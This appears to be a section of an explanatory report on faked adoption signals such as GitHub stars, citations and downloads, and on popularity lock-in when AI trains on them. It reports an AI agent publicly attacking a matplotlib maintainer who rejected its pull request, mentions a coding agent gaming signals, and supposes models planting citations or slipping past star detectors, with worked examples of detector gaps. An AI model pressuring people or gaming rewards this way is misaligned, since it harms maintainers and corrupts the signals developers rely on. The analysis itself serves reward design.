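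### Fake stars on GitHub

Buying a star is simpler than buying a citation because nobody has to write anything. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns:

- **Low activity.** An account stars one project, does at most one other thing there the same day, and is never active again.
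- **Lockstep.** A group of at least 50 accounts stars at least 10 of the same projects, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each project within a 30-day period.

The second pattern arises because sellers reuse accounts and promise quick delivery. Together the two patterns matched about 6 million stars. But some came from ordinary users who had lost interest in GitHub, and some fake accounts star popular projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only projects that had at least one month in which suspected stars numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of the total, and where suspected stars also exceeded 10% of the all-time total. That left 3.81 million stars across 18,617 projects, a better estimate of deliberate campaigns than the 6 million in the paper's title.

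Campaigns to fake stars became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars had been part of one.

Nobody can confirm from public data that a particular star is fake, so He and colleagues tested their method indirectly. It found 81% of the projects in a known malware network that used suspicious stars. By January 2025, 90% of the projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This is good evidence that most flagged projects broke some rule, but GitHub may have removed many of them for malware or piracy rather than for their stars.

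Most of the deleted projects had names advertising pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that they were probably used to spread malware. One project with 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspect, looked like a blockchain application but stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. In these cases the star count was worse than uninformative, because the fake stars were meant to make dangerous code look trustworthy. Among the flagged projects still online, AI was the largest category apart from spam and phishing, and many of the AI ones were academic projects or start-up products.

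### Do bought stars attract real ones?

Some of these buyers presumably hoped that fake popularity would attract real users. He and colleagues tested this by relating each month's real stars to earlier real and fake ones. Let $R_t$ and $F_t$ be a project's new real and fake stars in month $t$, and let $\bar R_t$ and $\bar F_t$ be its totals up to that month. Leaving out adjustments for the project and the month, the estimate was

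$$\begin{aligned}\log R_t ={}& 0.364\log R_{t-1} + 0.148\log R_{t-2} + 0.097\log \bar R_{t-3}\\ &+ 0.074\log F_{t-1} + 0.029\log F_{t-2} - 0.045\log \bar F_{t-3}.\end{aligned}$$

Doubling one month's fake stars is associated with about 5% more real stars the next month and 2% more the month after. Doubling the total of older fake stars is associated with about 3% fewer real stars. By comparison, doubling one month's real stars is associated with 29% more real stars the next month.

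Buying stars thus seems a poor way to win lasting attention, although the estimate may not be causal, because an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and neglect the project. The result gives little protection to an AI developer who uses stars as a reward, since purchased stars raise the count whether or not anyone else stars the project.

### Forks, packages and downloads

Forks can be faked too. About 7% of the accounts in star campaigns did almost nothing but star and fork repositories, in roughly equal amounts, and He and colleagues believe their owners sell both. Campaign accounts rarely opened discussions, proposed code or commented, and these activities are harder to fake.

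Another way to check a project's stars is to count the other software that depends on it. He and colleagues matched 229 of the flagged projects to 738 packages, which are pieces of software that programmers can install and build into their own. The typical package was linked to a project with 380 stars, yet 70% of the packages had no other public package depending on them. A forger could respond to this check by publishing packages that depend on the one being promoted, which would be easy for a coding agent.

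Downloads are even easier to fake where a registry counts every request, because a script can fetch the same package repeatedly. The study by He and colleagues did not measure faked downloads, so it cannot show how common they are.

### An agent that retaliated

An AI agent could also seek adoption by pressuring the people who decide whether to adopt its work. In February 2026, an agent submitted a pull request with a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. PC Gamer reported that the task was reserved for human contributors and that the volunteers were facing a flood of AI-generated code at the time. According to the programmer Willison (2026), the agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh as prejudiced and linked to it from the closed request.

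The agent appears to have run on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own. Shambaugh later obtained the "soul.md" file in which the agent's human operator had described its personality. The file shows that the operator shaped the agent's behavior, but not that the operator ordered the attack. Such a file instructs a model rather than training it, so the case is not evidence that a reward for accepted code taught the agent to retaliate.

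It does show a tactic that such a reward could reinforce. If a maintainer gives in to avoid a public quarrel, the record shows an accepted change, just as it would for good code. Tests for fake accounts would not detect this, because a real maintainer accepted the change. A developer would have to examine how the agent treated the maintainer as well as whether the code was accepted.

### What each signal costs to fake

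| Signal | Method | Reported price each | Trace left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-citation | Cite one's own papers | Free | Same author on both papers |
| Planted citation | Upload AI-written preprints | Almost free | Papers that mostly cite one another |
| Purchased citation | Pay a citation mill | \$5 to \$6 | Identical blocks of references |
| Star | Pay a merchant or trade with other users | \$0.10 to \$1.62 | Accounts that act together |
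| Fork | Use the same accounts | – | Accounts that do little but star and fork |
| Download | Run a script | Almost free | Repeated requests |

The \$300 that bought 50 citations would have bought 3,000 of the cheapest stars. For an AI system that can write and upload documents, planting citations may cost even less than buying stars. A model rewarded for its Google Scholar count could plant 380 citations by uploading 20 worthless papers instead of earning them with a discovery.

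Return visits and edit persistence are probably harder for outsiders to fake. They would have to keep accounts active for weeks or maintain a codebase in which the edits survive, and they would rarely benefit from improving another company's training data. The model being trained is more likely to game these signals, and it can do so without fake accounts, as Cursor's coding agent did.

### Detection, trusted sources and delay

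Detectors work best against forgers who add stars quickly. The lockstep test relies on sellers delivering within days or weeks, and the minimum of 50 suspected stars reflects the size of the packages they usually sell. An AI system promoting its own project would have no customers waiting, so it could pass both tests by adding a few stars a month from accounts that otherwise behaved normally. About 15% of the accounts in star campaigns already publish code and create projects as well, and He and colleagues could not always tell whether these were real people.

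Citation detectors have a similar gap. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a citation concentration index, $c^2$, the largest number $n$ such that $n$ papers each cite a scientist at least $n$ times. They multiply it by the share of the scientist's citations that come from papers citing the scientist at least $n$ times. Four scientists involved in public scandals scored above 5 on this adjusted index, while no Nobel laureate scored above 2.

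But suppose that a scientist with 500 ordinary citations, each from a different paper, buys 50 more, ten from each of five papers. Then $c^2 = 5$, and the adjusted index is

$$5 \times \frac{50}{550} \approx 0.45,$$

far too low to attract attention. If the seller spread the citations over 50 papers, $c^2$ would be 1. The index finds heavy users of citation mills and misses modest ones.

As with any other proxy, a model rewarded only for stars that a detector accepts could learn whatever methods the detector misses.

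Another defence is to count only adoption by trusted sources. Counting only citations in Scopus, a database that selects the journals it covers, would have removed 96% of the citations that five suspicious authors had received in their peak year. It would also have removed 43% of the apparently genuine citations to comparable ordinary authors. The filter can also be evaded. The seller that Ibrahim and colleagues dealt with offered citations from 22 journals and said that Scopus covered 14 of them.

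For software, He and colleagues suggest giving more weight to stars from established users or from programmers who use the project. This would make throwaway accounts nearly worthless, but it would also make trusted accounts more valuable to hijack or rent, and it could undercount useful work by newcomers. They also suggest hiding stars from suspicious accounts. Ignoring such stars seems safer than penalising the projects that receive them, since a penalty would let anyone damage a rival by buying it 50 stars.

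Delay can raise a forger's costs if fake records disappear before the developer counts them, and the size of the increase depends on how actively someone removes them. One GitHub project still had 175 of its 197 suspected fake stars after a year, while another had lost almost all of its 149. For the first project, waiting a year would have raised the cost per surviving star by only 13%. On Google Scholar, citations remained even after the papers containing them were deleted, so waiting would not have raised the forger's costs.

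Delaying the reward also gives a forger time to prepare. One flagged project began as an apparently ordinary machine-learning program, then added a link to malware six months later. A developer who rewarded projects for surviving six months would have rewarded this one just before the link was added.

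## Experiments and records on early popularity and lock-in

An adoption record can be misleading even when nobody fakes it. When people can see what others have chosen, an option with a lucky early lead gets chosen more often, which sociologists call cumulative advantage. In experiments, this makes success more unequal and harder to predict, but better options usually recover as long as people can still find and judge them. That recovery could be weaker in a closed loop, where an AI trained on adoption records also influences what people adopt. There is good evidence for some steps in this loop, but others are still inferences.

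### How a lead feeds on itself

Put one red ball and one blue ball in an urn. Draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same colour. After two rounds the urn holds one, two or three red balls, each with probability 1/3. After $n$ rounds,

$$P(k \text{ red balls}) = \frac{1}{n+1}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, n+1.$$

Every final share is therefore equally likely. In a fifth of runs, one colour ends up with at least 90% of the balls, although the colours do not differ. Early draws have the most influence on the result. For example, once the urn holds eight red balls and two blue ones, red has a 98% chance of ending with the majority.

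A difference in quality eventually decides the outcome, but it can take a very long time. Suppose each draw is 10% more likely to pick any given red ball than any given blue one. Red's share will approach 100%, but the number of red balls must grow about 2,000-fold to halve the ratio of blue to red. If each red ball were twice as likely to be picked as each blue one, fourfold growth would be enough.

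*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. A railway gauge, for example, becomes more useful as more connecting lines use it. Arthur showed that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily the best, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily undo the result. Software libraries probably work similarly, since a library with many users attracts bug reports, tutorials and add-ons. Choosing the popular library may be sensible even if another would have served everyone better had it gained the early lead.

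The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that history matters but doubt that markets often get stuck with inferior products. *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995) distinguishes three cases. In the first, early events influence later ones without any waste. In the second, people regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. Only the third, in which people could feasibly have recognised and reached a better outcome but did not, is a market failure. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly beat a better layout by August Dvorak, but Liebowitz and Margolis dispute that history. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) reviewed such cases and found no empirical support for inferior lock-in in private markets, but added that less is known outside markets. Their finding may therefore not apply to citations or to most stars and forks, which fall outside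 markets.

*Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010) says that Doug Puffert's history of railway gauges takes a middle position. It quotes a review saying that the people choosing gauges lacked perfect foresight but understood the feedback and tried to lock in the standard they preferred. The company behind a popular AI assistant could try to do the same with the software the assistant recommends.

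Proven cases of lock-in may be rare because lock-in is rare, or because nobody can observe how the losing option would have done with a better start. Experiments avoid this problem by repeating the same competition several times from the same starting point.

### The music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. A second group also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. They measured a song's quality by its popularity in the first group, where listeners chose independently.

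They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random order and then with the most popular songs at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009) give these figures for the people who saw download counts. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if every song has the same number of downloads to 1 if one song has nearly all of them.

| Measure | Random order | Sorted by popularity |
|---|---|---|
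| Chance of listening to the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient across the eight worlds | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. A song's market share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Sorting by popularity increased these differences by about another 50%, though this could be due to chance.

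Quality still mattered, in that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. An adoption record could therefore help a developer avoid the worst outputs but be little help in identifying the best of the good ones. Better prediction would not fully solve this, because the same song had different results in different worlds and a developer sees only one.

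A sequel, *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), tested whether false popularity could become real. Partway through, the researchers inverted the rankings and download counts, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa. Among 12,207 participants, false popularity became partly real for most songs, a self-fulfilling prophecy, but this did not hold for the market as a whole. The best song recovered, and in the second half of the downloads after the switch, it received more than the song that had taken its place, by 99 to 58 in one world and 75 to 74 in the other.

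### A single vote

The music market was artificial, but similar effects appear on real websites. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly altered the ratings of comments on a news-sharing site. A fake positive vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote positively and raised final ratings by 25% on average. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. Positive votes led to more positive votes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or entertainment.

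Fake negative votes had no clear lasting effect. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) explains that some people followed the negative vote while others corrected it, and the two responses cancelled out in the long run.

The correction was less complete on Reddit. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes an experiment in which Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger gave random votes to new posts and checked the scores of 93,019 posts four days later. One upvote raised the final score by 11%, or about three points, and one downvote lowered it by 5.2%.

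These experiments show that a tiny push can distort a score, which is a problem for a reward based on small differences in popularity. They don't show lock-in, because they did not test whether bad comments or posts permanently overtook good ones.

### When better options recover

Whether a false lead lasts depends on how strongly people follow it. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt gives a simple condition. Let $x$ be the share of past adopters who chose the inferior option, and $P(x)$ the chance that the next person chooses it. The lead can sustain itself only if

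$$P(x) \geq x.$$

Suppose 15% of people would choose the inferior option on their own judgement, but 95% of early adopters happened to choose it. If the next people give equal weight to their own judgement and to the crowd, 55% of them will choose it. The option's lead then shrinks, so later adopters face less pressure to conform.

The same reasoning gives the speed of the correction. Let $q$ be the share who would choose the inferior option independently, and let people give weight $\varepsilon$ to their own judgement and $1-\varepsilon$ to the crowd. When the total number of adoptions has grown by a factor of $k$, the inferior option's expected share has moved from $x_0$ to

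$$x_k = q + (x_0 - q)\,k^{-\varepsilon}.$$

The table applies this to the example, with $q = 0.15$ and $x_0 = 0.95$.

| Weight on own judgement | Growth in adoptions before the inferior option loses its majority |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5-fold |
| 25% | 27-fold |
| 10% | About 3,900-fold |
| 5% | About 15 million-fold |

So even a little independent judgement prevents permanent lock-in under these assumptions, but the correction may take longer than the product or research field lasts.

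Van de Rijt reanalysed earlier experiments and found that people usually relied on their own judgement enough for errors to shrink. In Solomon Asch's classic study, 37% of answers followed a unanimous group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line. When one other person gave the right answer, only 9% did. In the music market, the average rank correlation between downloads and quality rose from 0.63 in the first half of the downloads to 0.78 in the second when songs were listed in random order. When the most popular songs came first, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66. The correlation fell in only one of the 16 worlds. After the inverted rankings, every false lead that an inferior song had gained shrank.

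Most of these experiments ended before the correction was complete, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with seven choices between pairs of pictures, songs and texts. The better option, again meaning the one that most people would choose independently, eventually won in every trial. The result therefore does not show that crowds correct errors that most individuals share.

Salganik and Watts had expected inequality and unpredictability to change little if their experiments had continued. Part of the disagreement may come from what each measured. Total downloads include early choices, so they change slowly even when recent listeners are choosing well. A developer could reduce this problem by rewarding recent adoption instead of totals, though recent adopters can still see the old totals.

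Van de Rijt names several conditions under which recovery may fail. People may never come across the unpopular option, or they may face punishment for choosing it. Popularity may also make an option more valuable, as in Arthur's model. An AI assistant could contribute to the first condition if it recommends one library and the user never looks at the others.

### Feedback between models and users

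Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models and their users can trap each other in false beliefs. Models learn what people think, repeat it to them, and then learn from people who have heard it repeated.

In their mathematical model, $M$ users and one AI adviser estimate an unknown number. At every step each user makes a new measurement, which contains some random error. The adviser combines the users' beliefs and tells them the result. Users treat this as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. Suppose the adviser discounts each user's confidence by a factor $\lambda_1$, and users discount the adviser's by $\lambda_2$. Confidence that passes from the adviser to the users and back again is multiplied by

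$$M\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

If this multiplier is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. Above 1, the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong value. With 100 users, the multiplier exceeds 1 when both discount factors are just above 0.1. If both are 0.2, the multiplier is 4, and ten round trips magnify early confidence about a million times, far faster than new measurements accumulate.

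The proof shows that the group settles on a wrong value, but that value may be close to the right one. If 100 users make independent errors, the average of their first measurements will typically be off by only a tenth as much as a single user's. Errors that users share, which might include enthusiasm for a fashionable research topic, would not average out. Qiu and colleagues point out that people may trust an adviser less when it speaks for a larger group, and that fact-checking and knowledge gained independently of people can work against lock-in.

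They then simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy held an opinion taken from a Reddit debate and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all the copies' opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. This is weak evidence about people, because all the participants were the same language model and received no new facts about the topic.

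The usage data are more realistic. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the ideas in users' messages, grouped related ones, and measured how diverse the ideas were. They were mainly interested in ideas about morality, politics and religion.

The diversity of these ideas fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. In all three testable cases, the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, after adjusting for differences between users and other factors, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after the switches, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

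The timing is suggestive, but new versions differ from old ones in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not yet know why the drops occurred. Less diversity is not always harmful, since people may be converging on something true.

Qiu and colleagues also cite research indicating that language models favour popular beliefs. Models probably favour popular papers and software libraries too, because these appear more often in their training text. A model may also write better code with a library it has seen thousands of times, so recommending that library could be right for the user while adding to the library's lead.

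### Scientists who use AI

The clearest records of AI use and a narrowing of focus come from science. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

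Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. That works out to about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, so much of the difference in citations comes from publishing more. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Better-funded or more ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner, but the advantages in output and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

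To measure the range of topics, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the spread of equal-sized samples of papers with and without AI. The spread of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller, so research using AI was somewhat more concentrated than other research. This does not mean that science as a whole narrowed by 4.63%, since fewer than 1% of the papers used AI.

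Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many scientists work on the same popular problems without building on each other's results. Citations were more unequal among AI papers (Gini coefficient 0.754) than among non-AI papers (0.690).

The likely cause of the narrowing is the availability of data. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data and had almost no relation to a topic's earlier impact or funding priority. Most of the study period came before today's language models, and the AI tools in use were not optimized to earn citations. The study is therefore evidence that individual rewards can rise while a field's range narrows. It is not evidence that training on citations causes the narrowing, and it cannot fully establish that AI use caused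 either change.

### What a closed loop would add

A developer who trained on citations or adoption would connect several of these effects.

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Visible popularity attracts further choices | Measured in randomised experiments with songs, comments and posts |
| Conversations with AI change people's opinions | Measured in randomised experiments on political persuasion |
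| Models favour what is already popular | Some evidence for beliefs; inferred for papers and libraries |
| Training on citation records leads a model to propose ideas that look more citable | Measured, with other language models as judges |
| AI advice changes which papers people cite and which libraries they use | Inferred |
| Those choices enter later training data and strengthen the same preferences | Inferred, with suggestive evidence from ChatGPT use |

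The inferred steps are plausible, but how strong they are matters more than whether they exist. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the same feedback fades away if the multiplier is below 1 and takes over if it is above 1. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for citations or software.

Training on total adoption could also change the kind of feedback. In the earlier example, people followed the crowd in proportion to its size. A model rewarded for recommending whatever has the most adoptions would instead recommend the leader every time. Suppose a fraction $f$ of users accept the recommendation and the rest use their own judgement. The inferior option's share of new choices is then

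$$f + (1-f)\,q.$$

If 15% of people would choose the worse option independently, it keeps its majority permanently once more than 41% of users follow the recommendation. If 40% would choose it independently, only 17% need to follow the recommendation. Lock-in therefore needs fewer followers when the options are closer in quality, but it also does less harm.

Rewarding the model based on the share of randomly chosen users who adopt each option could prevent this, because the model would learn that most people prefer the less popular one. But if popularity has made the leading option more useful, as Arthur described, those users might reasonably prefer it too.

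### Exploration and diversity

Exploration means trying options that do not currently look best in order to learn more about them. One common method adds a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried options:

$$\text{score}_i = \hat r_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here $\hat r_i$ is the estimated reward of option $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has tried it, $t$ is the total number of trials, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose an established library has an estimated reward of 0.35 after 400 trials, and a new one has 0.30 after four. With $c = 0.1$ and 1,000 trials in total, their scores are 0.36 and 0.43, so the system tries the new one.

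The music experiments offer indirect support for an exploration bonus. Downloads matched quality better when the songs were in random order, which gave unpopular songs a better chance of attracting listeners. In a later experiment with an older and more international group, participants listened to about twice as many songs and success seemed less unpredictable. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. But the two groups also differed in other ways, and neither comparison tested an exploration bonus.

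A little exploration doesn't help much if the developer still rewards total adoption. Suppose 90% of users follow a recommendation for the leader and 10% compare the options themselves. In the first example, the inferior leader would still get 91.5% of new choices. Exploration helps when the developer uses the explorers' choices as evidence. A thousand explorers would be more than enough to show that only about 15% prefer the leader.

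Exploration is much slower with delayed signals. Novel papers would need the longest trials because they often gain recognition late, so a developer who stopped exploring after low early counts would abandon some of the work that exploration is meant to protect.

A diversity term rewards outputs for differing from others:

$$R = \text{adoption} + \beta \times \text{distance from other outputs}$$

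Rewarding difference can keep a model from repeating one successful formula, but difference is also a proxy. A model could earn the extra reward with odd combinations of topics that produce nothing useful. The result also depends on which outputs the developer compares, since eight ideas can differ from one another and still all belong to the same fashionable field. Hao and colleagues found that the papers citing a single AI paper covered 3.46% more ground on average than those citing a single non-AI paper, yet AI research as a whole covered less. A diversity term calculated only within small groups of papers could therefore miss a narrowing of the field.

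Diversity terms keep alternatives available but do not show which ones are good. To find that out, a developer needs people whose choices do not depend on the feedback loop, like the listeners who saw no download counts. A company with a coding assistant could show a random group of users several suitable libraries in random order, without popularity figures, and check months later which ones they had kept. It could then compare their choices with those of users who received the assistant's usual recommendation. A growing gap between the groups would suggest that the assistant was steering people towards libraries they would not otherwise have chosen.
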